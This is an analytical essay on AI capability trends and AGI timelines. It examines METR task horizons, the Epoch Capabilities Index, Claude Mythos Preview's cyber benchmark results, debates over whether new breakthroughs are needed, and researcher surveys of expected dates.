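To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and few of its tasks are still too hard for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people doing just five of those 31, and the lengths of the others are estimates. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, METR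 might have given its harder tasks to better people, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

The noise has made it hard to tell how fast the frontier is moving. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours a few weeks later. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12 hours literally.

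*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did much worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

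Ordinary work is harder for AI than METR's tasks for similar reasons. It often depends on other people and on knowledge that nobody has written down, and a computer can't always tell whether the result is good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own research tasks. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October they still failed at more than half of these tasks, which are far shorter than 16 hours.

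Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and the benchmark trend is widening. Naam finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could do at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Growth was faster at lower success rates. October's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than March's did on two-to-four-hour ones, so at those success rates the length had more than doubled in seven months. Agents clearly do worse on real work than on the benchmark, but a few months of data from one company are too little to show how fast they are improving at real work.

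### The speed-up of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of test than METR's horizon does. Epoch AI combined nearly 40 benchmarks when it introduced the index in 2025. The underlying idea is that each model has an ability θ and each benchmark has a difficulty b, and that the model's expected score depends on the difference:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The constant a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models from different years may have no useful test in common, but other models share tests with both and so link them. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

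Epoch AI analysed models up to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines, joined at a bend, to the best scores over time. The lines fit best with the bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The uncertainty is considerable because only 17 models set records. The 90% interval for the speedup runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the bend could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

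Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted later models, which guards against choosing a complicated curve that merely fits noise. The ECI, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score all showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The data were best described by one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

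The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may have been smaller in other fields.

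### A step or a steeper slope?

When a single model scores above the trend, progress may have jumped once or it may have sped up. Suppose scores have been rising by 10 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above the trend line. If this is a one-off jump, the best models a year later will still be 5 points above the old line. If the rate doubled to 20 points a year six months before the model came out, they will be 15 points above it. Both explanations fit the new model's score equally well, so only later models' scores can distinguish them.

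Enough models have come out since the 2024 change to measure it. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. On September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models at 132.6. The 4.7-point step equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 9, 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162.0, while the non-reasoning line would have reached 143.7. About a quarter of that 18-point gap came from the initial step and the rest from the steeper slope.

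These lines also explain why Epoch AI's earlier analysis placed the bend in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was public. That analysis required the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a step. Extended backwards, the two separate lines cross in about February 2024, so a joined pair would naturally bend near there.

Within the same few months, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more compute to answer each question, so this evidence doesn't show that reasoning training alone caused the change. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

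### Bigger training runs in 2025

The year 2025 was a good test of whether large increases in compute tend to produce sudden new abilities. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and several ran training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that this might bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by the time GPT-5 was out, meaning that models would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours, but it didn't. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps, and that AGI before 2029 now seemed substantially less likely.

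The ECI supports that description. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the trend line for reasoning models gives 150.1 for that day. METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, which was still less than half of eight hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, by METR's central estimate, about six months after GPT-5 came out. An unusually large investment had produced fast, steady progress rather than a leap, and someone who expected a leap could easily mistake that for a slowdown.

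### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organisations on April 7, 2026, because of its hacking ability. Hacking a program involves finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

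Some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on many benchmarks, which hid the gap until harder benchmarks came out.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use for finding flaws, so much of the rise may have come from people searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI scanners had already examined.

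The UK's AI Security Institute also tested whole attacks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview completed a long chain of steps on a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. As in the 20-step example, a modest improvement in reliability at each step could have produced this result. Even so, the difference between an attacker who never gets through and one who sometimes does matters a great deal to the owner of a real network.

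Outside cybersecurity, there is less sign of a jump. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June. It scored 162.5 on the ECI, half a point above the trend, or about two weeks of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos wasn't a break in the trend, given how much larger it was than earlier models and how much time had passed. Mowshowitz adds that being able to build larger models again is effectively a break itself, and that hacking ability had crossed a dangerous threshold.

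Later evidence suggests that progress has sped up, at least at one company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this explanation no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR, which had access to those models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders see only the models a company releases, so they can easily mistake a faster pace for a single jump.

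## Does AGI need another breakthrough, and how long might one take?

Researchers disagree about whether today's methods can lead to AGI, and results from 2026 narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. The disagreement matters less for when AGI might arrive than people tend to assume, because a necessary breakthrough could still come by 2030, and some people who think AGI needs one expect it within a few years.

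### The case for present methods

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, restated his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). Experience since 2017 is the best argument for it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index has sped up since then.

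But that speed-up came with reasoning models, and in 2022 few people would have counted large-scale training to reason as an existing method. Anyone who says in 2026 that present methods are enough is relying on more methods than Amodei had in 2017.

Other company leaders are confident too. R&D World reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, puts himself "70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years. He means AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though still unevenly. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's CEO, said in May 2026 that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) links this forecast to his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. Barfield's *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (2025) reported that many researchers dismissed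 such claims as marketing, though some of the critics now have companies to promote too.

Marcus replies that scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's Law, and that such trends eventually end. He's right that nothing guarantees they will continue, but his examples are weaker. He says Meta's Llama 4 fell short of the trend and GPT-5 was "just okay", though GPT-5 scored almost exactly on the ECI's trend line for reasoning models.

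Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet in March 2026 that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat, because Altman had said fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman said only that a much better method can be found. He could still think that the current one would also reach AGI, but more slowly.

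Marcus also listed Hassabis among those who no longer believe in pure scaling, two months before Hassabis expressed confidence in the industry's path. Marcus's description and Hassabis's statement could both be accurate if that path includes some new methods. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, takes a similar middle position. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers".

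### Yann LeCun and the physical world

LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for human-level AI. He left Meta in November 2025 to start a company called AMI, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

Yann LeCun often illustrates his view that training on text alone will never bring AI to human-level intelligence by comparing a language model's data with a child's, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion fragments of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about 115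 terabytes through sight, roughly as much data as the largest language models have read.

The figures are reasonable, but they compare amounts of raw data, not how much can be learned from it. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. People blind from birth reach human-level intelligence without visual data. Even if text alone is never enough, developers can train models on other kinds of data too.

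LeCun's point about how quickly people learn is harder to answer. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, he said in Seoul in October 2026, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a new task without training. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, but that is still very little. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he attributes the gap to how predictable language is. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody can list every possible next moment of a street scene.

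鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* reports that LeCun thinks language models have two flaws developers can't patch. They don't predict what their actions will do to the world, and they don't plan by searching through such predictions. When asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommended walking because it was close, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

His alternative is a world model, a system that learns to predict the consequences of actions without predicting every pixel. If someone pushes an open bottle of water, it should predict that the bottle may fall over, but not how the light will move across the glass. One such model, LeWorldModel, has only 15 million parameters and succeeded 96% of the time on a simple control task called Push-T, which shows that the approach can work on a small problem. GPT-3 was over 11,000 times larger, and nobody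 knows how well world models would do at that size.

LeCun attributes language models' success in mathematics and programming to the predictable sequences these fields involve. The mathematical results of 2026 fit poorly with that explanation, because a proof that eluded everyone for over 160 years was not predictable in any ordinary sense. Understanding AI reports that in March 2026 Terence Tao said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas.

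A better explanation is that computers can check proofs and programs, which suits reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. A version of LeCun's objection still stands, because much of what people do is hard to test, and a model that settles famous conjectures might still be bad at tasks such as planning a wedding.

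Whether AGI needs the breakthrough LeCun wants depends on how AGI is defined. In his design, language models would keep handling language, code, mathematics and paperwork, while a world model would handle planning and the physical world. His objections apply much less to an Automated Coder than to full automation of labour, which includes plumbing and nursing.

LeCun doesn't think the wait will be long, either. In October 2025 he said that language models would be obsolete within five years and world models would dominate within a few, according to The Financial News (2025). In mid-2026 he predicted that by early 2027 everyone would see the need for a new paradigm, though a solution might not exist by then. With weeks to go, that prediction looks likely to fail, since researchers were still divided in the latest survey.

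### Gary Marcus and hybrid systems

Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with conventional programs that reason and plan by explicit rules. He calls this neurosymbolic AI. His article *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a Tufts University study that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces without putting a larger one on a smaller one. With three pieces, a hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot-control model. With four pieces, which neither kind of model had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used close to a hundredth of the energy.

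The result is valid but narrow, because programmers have long known a procedure that solves the Tower of Hanoi with any number of pieces, which gives a system that includes a planner an enormous advantage. Few jobs have such a procedure, as the makers of expert systems found.

By November 2026 Marcus was arguing that AI companies had taken his advice. He told an interviewer that since late 2023 they had been adding traditional programming around their models while letting the public think they were only making the models bigger. Infobae's columnist points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose code the company accidentally published in March. Researchers estimated that 98.4% of the more than 500,000 lines were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

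Counting lines of code can't show which part of the system does the reasoning. The columnist also notes that an expert system's rules contained the specialist's knowledge, whereas here the model supplies the knowledge and the rules manage permissions, tools and memory.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence for hybrids. Claude, a statistical model, helped find the argument, and Lean confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's checker as an older, rigidly formal and literal style of computation. Nobody could have checked such a long proof without the checker.

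However, Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s. If AGI needs only combinations of this kind, Marcus's diagnosis gives little reason to expect a long wait, because the main components already exist and well-funded companies are combining them. He could reply that today's hybrids are too crude to count. In his November 13, 2026 post, *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he mostly argues instead that language models cost too much and remain unreliable.

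### What surveys of researchers show

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the best-known survey on this question in March 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to Teun van der Weij.

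The 76% may be based on only some of the survey's respondents. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% chose robots and other AI with a body, and 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on about 150 to 170 people who were interested enough to pick the subject.

The survey's experts also blamed the design of current models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* includes the objection that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits. Numbers pass through such a circuit only once, from input to output, which limits how much work it can do on a hard problem. Reasoning models, which were only six months old when the survey came out, partly avoid this limit by writing out steps and reading them back.

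A newer poll by the publication Cybernews, run from October 1 to 9, 2026, surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the poll can't establish that most researchers think a breakthrough is needed.

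The drop from 76% to 52% in a year and a half doesn't show that doubts about scaling fell, because the two polls differed in their questions and respondents. North Americans made up 53% of the AAAI's respondents but 21.4% of Cybernews's. The newer poll also came too early to capture reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The same 103 respondents also said when they expected AGI, which Cybernews defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of them, 23 said it already exists, 25 expected it within two years and 20 in three to five years, for a total of 68. Another question found that 54 thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two groups add up to 122, so at least 19 people must be in both. If none of the 23 who said AGI already exists also said it needs a breakthrough, then at least 19 people expected both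 the breakthrough and AGI within five years.

### How long might a breakthrough take?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if language models can't become AGI, that doesn't mean AGI is far away. He thinks AGI will probably use neural networks and deep learning, so he asks how far back in AI's development we would have to go before taking a different path. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace language models. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, and modern deep learning was sixteen by Alexander's dating.

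He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. To see where the rule comes from, suppose that we are living at a random point in the gap between two breakthroughs. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a years have passed and more than t remain, that fraction is less than a ÷ (a + t). Since every fraction is equally likely, the probability of this is also a ÷ (a + t):

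chance of waiting more than t further years = a ÷ (a + t)

Under this formula, the median wait is as long as the gap so far, and there is a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within a third of that time. For an advance as big as the transformer, the median is nine years, with a 25% chance within three. For one as big as deep learning, the median is sixteen years, with a 25% chance within about five. Yin and Wang's formula for waits between records has the same form, but counts attempts instead of years.

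Lindy's Law assumes that the longer people have waited for a breakthrough, the longer they should expect to keep waiting. The natural alternative is to assume that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year. A median wait of nine years would then require a 7.4% chance each year, and a median of sixteen years would require 4.2%.

| Chance that the breakthrough has come | Lindy, 9 years | Constant chance, 9 years | Lindy, 16 years | Constant chance, 16 years |
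|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 3.7 years | 5.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 9 years | 16 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 18 years | 48 years | 32 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 30 years | 144 years | 53 years |

Alexander's main claim holds up well under this change. With a nine-year median wait, the chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years is 25% under Lindy's Law and 21% if the chance is constant over time. The choice of assumption affects the late dates much more. The average wait is 13 years with a constant chance but infinite under Lindy's Law, because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly.

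The estimate depends more on the choice of starting event than on the choice of formula. If training models to reason was as important as the transformer, the count starts in 2024 and the median wait is two years. Dating deep learning from the 1986 paper on backpropagation gives a median of forty years, and it takes more than thirteen years to reach a 25% chance. A stricter standard for what counts as a breakthrough tends to put the last one further in the past. The formula's result is no more reliable than the judgement about which advance to count from.

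Applying the rule to the past shows how far off it can be. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median date of 1985 for the next advance. On Alexander's list, the next advance came in 2010. The rule would have given a 21% chance of a wait that long, which makes it unlikely but not implausible. If the list had included backpropagation, the estimate would have been off by one year.

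The calculation also assumes that one breakthrough will be enough. If AGI needs two advances as big as the transformer, one after the other, and each has a 7.4% chance per year, the chance of getting both is about 2% within three years and 15% within nine, compared with 50% within nine years for a single advance. Someone who thinks AI lacks both an understanding of the physical world and a good way to keep learning after training could reasonably expect a long wait.

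Alexander argues that the time between advances tends to stay roughly constant, even if people have already made the easy discoveries, because fields also gain researchers. He expects a new method to become useful quickly, because companies already have the compute for it. That assumes the method will run well on existing hardware and learn from existing data, but a method that learns by acting in the world might have to gather its own data.

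He also thinks that leading companies won't risk money on new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have. That estimate depends heavily on whether they will have good proposals by then.

### Do breakthroughs use up the ideas behind the next one?

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They argue that researchers make breakthroughs by recombining ideas that the dominant method hasn't absorbed, and that each success draws people away from such ideas. Neural networks, for example, survived for decades as a minority interest, and if everyone had switched to expert systems in 1985, nobody would have been ready to build AlexNet.

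The study covers 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It takes the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across those words each year. The coefficient is 0 if every word is equally common and approaches 1 if a few words dominate. It barely changed until 2017, even after AlexNet, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55%. Researchers switched between AI, computer systems and theory 918,862 times, and 53.81% of those switches were into AI.

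Across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' average confidence in their judgements also fell, from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025 on a five-point scale. But nearly all the conferences on the study's list date from 2023 or later, so a change in which conferences the data cover may explain part of the fall.

Lu and colleagues tracked the supply of ideas by treating every noun as an idea. They counted an idea as "stable" in a given year if at least ten papers used it that year and at least ten used it the next, and as dead after three years without being stable. New ideas multiplied after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then became rarer. Each time, the number of living ideas rose towards a higher ceiling and later dropped below it. The drop was slight after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. In the period of large language models, the number has already begun to bend downwards. They found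 the same cycle in structural biology, after a new kind of microscopy and after AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

They warn that the years since 2022 are too few for a definite claim about language models, and their definition of a stable idea makes the evidence from those years even weaker. Their data end in 2025, so no idea can meet the test for that year, which requires ten papers in 2026. Unless they left out the final year, their method would add no new ideas for 2025 and count some existing ones as dead too early. The number of living ideas would then fall at the end even if nothing had changed. The drop after AlexNet doesn't have this problem, but it was modest.

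The nouns in papers are also a rough measure of the approaches researchers are trying. A hundred papers about language models might each use a different method and still share most of their vocabulary. So the rise in the Gini coefficient is good evidence that computer scientists now write about fewer subjects, but weaker evidence that they are trying fewer ways to build AI.

The study counts three breakthroughs, about five years apart: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and large language models around 2022. It doesn't show that breakthroughs are taking longer to arrive, and Lu and colleagues say the cycle is getting shorter. Their evidence supports a warning about the next breakthrough, but the wait for it hasn't yet been unusually long.

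### More researchers, and AI as a researcher

Alexander answers such worries by pointing out that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy had been halving about every thirteen years, a decline that a field can offset by growing 5.5% a year. But Lu and colleagues object that ten thousand researchers who converge on one method don't explore ten thousand directions. That is true, but if a field quadruples while the share working on alternatives falls from 40% to 10%, the number of people working on them stays the same. Investors are also funding some of that work, including a billion dollars for AMI.

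AI is also being used in the search. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman hopes AI will help him find his new architecture. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an encouraging precedent. People had good reason to think it would need new ideas, and a week before it appeared, forecasters still expected to wait until 2035.

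More AI systems doing research won't necessarily mean more varied research, because systems that learned from the same papers may well propose similar experiments. Lu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* whose title says that AI tools "expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus".

How much automated researchers help will also depend on what kind of breakthrough is missing. An AI can test a new design for a language model by training a small one, and the transformer's advantage was clear even at that scale. Testing a method that has to learn from the physical world is much slower. LeCun complains that developers have to collect new demonstrations for almost every new task they give a robot, and an automated researcher would have to wait for that data too.

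## What dates have experts given, and how did their earlier forecasts fare?

AI's founders expected machines to match people within about twenty years, and they were badly wrong. Researchers surveyed since 2012 have mostly put the date around the middle of this century, and the estimate in the longest series of surveys has moved from 2061 to 2042. Most of the recent forecasts underestimated what AI would be able to do by now, but people who expected little effect on jobs and economic growth have been right so far.

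### Early predictions and the twenty-year joke

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Machines were still far from meeting Simon's forecast in 1985, when one of the most admired AI systems was XCON, which configured orders for computers.

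Failures like these explain the joke that AGI is always twenty years away. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest people, but few will remember to check the prediction when the date arrives.

Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites 2012 research as showing that experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's. That claim is a little too strong because many of the predicted dates hadn't passed and nobody knew when AGI would arrive. A study at that time could show that experts and amateurs gave similar dates and that the expired predictions had failed, but not whose remaining predictions were more accurate.

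The joke that AGI is always the same number of years away fits individual pundits better than it fits surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. If the gap had stayed the same, a 2024 survey should have given a date in the 2050s, but the one AI Impacts ran that December gave 2042. AI Impacts also used a more demanding definition than the earlier poll, which required a machine to do most professions as well as a typical person.

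### Four surveys since 2016

AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the dates from the first three surveys, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) gives those from the fourth, which AI Impacts didn't publish until September 2026. Each date is the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

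| Survey | Researchers | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The date researchers forecast for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which ChatGPT was released.

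The surveys also ask when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and these forecasts changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, while the HLMI date moved 13 years. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. But researchers in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, even though they had become more optimistic about AI as a whole.

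For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 answers, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had already objected to the previous survey's 15% response rate, because researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened it. AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups it could compare, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't answer.

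The survey probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers expect AGI sooner, as their bosses do, the 2042 date is later than the field's real average. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the mathematical results of 2026.

### A gap of 56 years between two similar questions

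The 2024 survey put full automation of labour in 2098, 56 years after HLMI. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, and the survey reports that the reason for such a large gap is unknown.

They point to two differences in the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, people also had to give dates for four occupations, including surgeon, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will naturally give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

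The answers also depend on whether people have to supply a year or a probability. Adamczewski lists the raw answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting:

| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance reach 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |

The HLMI answer in the second row would be about 50% if both ways of asking measured the same belief. In the combined results, respondents asked for years put HLMI 17 years away, and those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random, so the wording caused the difference.

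Most researchers probably don't have a worked-out forecast and come up with one when somebody asks. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable, instead of saying that the experts disagree. But they also disagree. In 2023, even among people who answered the same HLMI question, 15% expected a 50% chance within seven years and another 15% thought a 50% chance was at least fifty years away. For full automation, a few people gave such large numbers that the average answer was about 784,000 years.

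Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation as two versions of one question and gives them equal weight. For the 2023 survey, this puts the median at 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining the two prevents people from quoting whichever date suits them. Of seven academic papers he found that cited either date, six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI. But 2073 isn't a typical researcher's view, because answers on the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 formed large groups near zero and near 100%, with far fewer in between.

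The survey contains a third estimate that doesn't depend on either definition. Researchers said how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance while they had worked in it, and AI Impacts extrapolated that rate. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date, though it relies on researchers' impressions of their own fields and omits any area that nobody in the sample works on.

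The changes between surveys are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because any bias from the wording should affect every survey similarly. Both dates have moved much earlier since 2022. The wording still affects the dates more than eight years of progress did. The HLMI date moved by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, which is a third of the gap between the two questions' dates.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

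The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In June 2026 it published the dates these groups gave for AGI in April and May. The milestone was affordable AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

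According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster's date for AGI was 2047, and the median expert's was 2050. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median probability of that was 80% in each group.

The panel gave a later date than the AI Impacts survey for a milestone that looks easier, since HLMI includes physical work. The panel also answered 16 months later, after a period of fast progress, which should have made its date earlier. The difference probably comes from who was on the panel and how the question was worded. Outperforming top professionals in every office job, one by one, may sound harder than doing "every task", just as automating occupations sounds harder than automating tasks.

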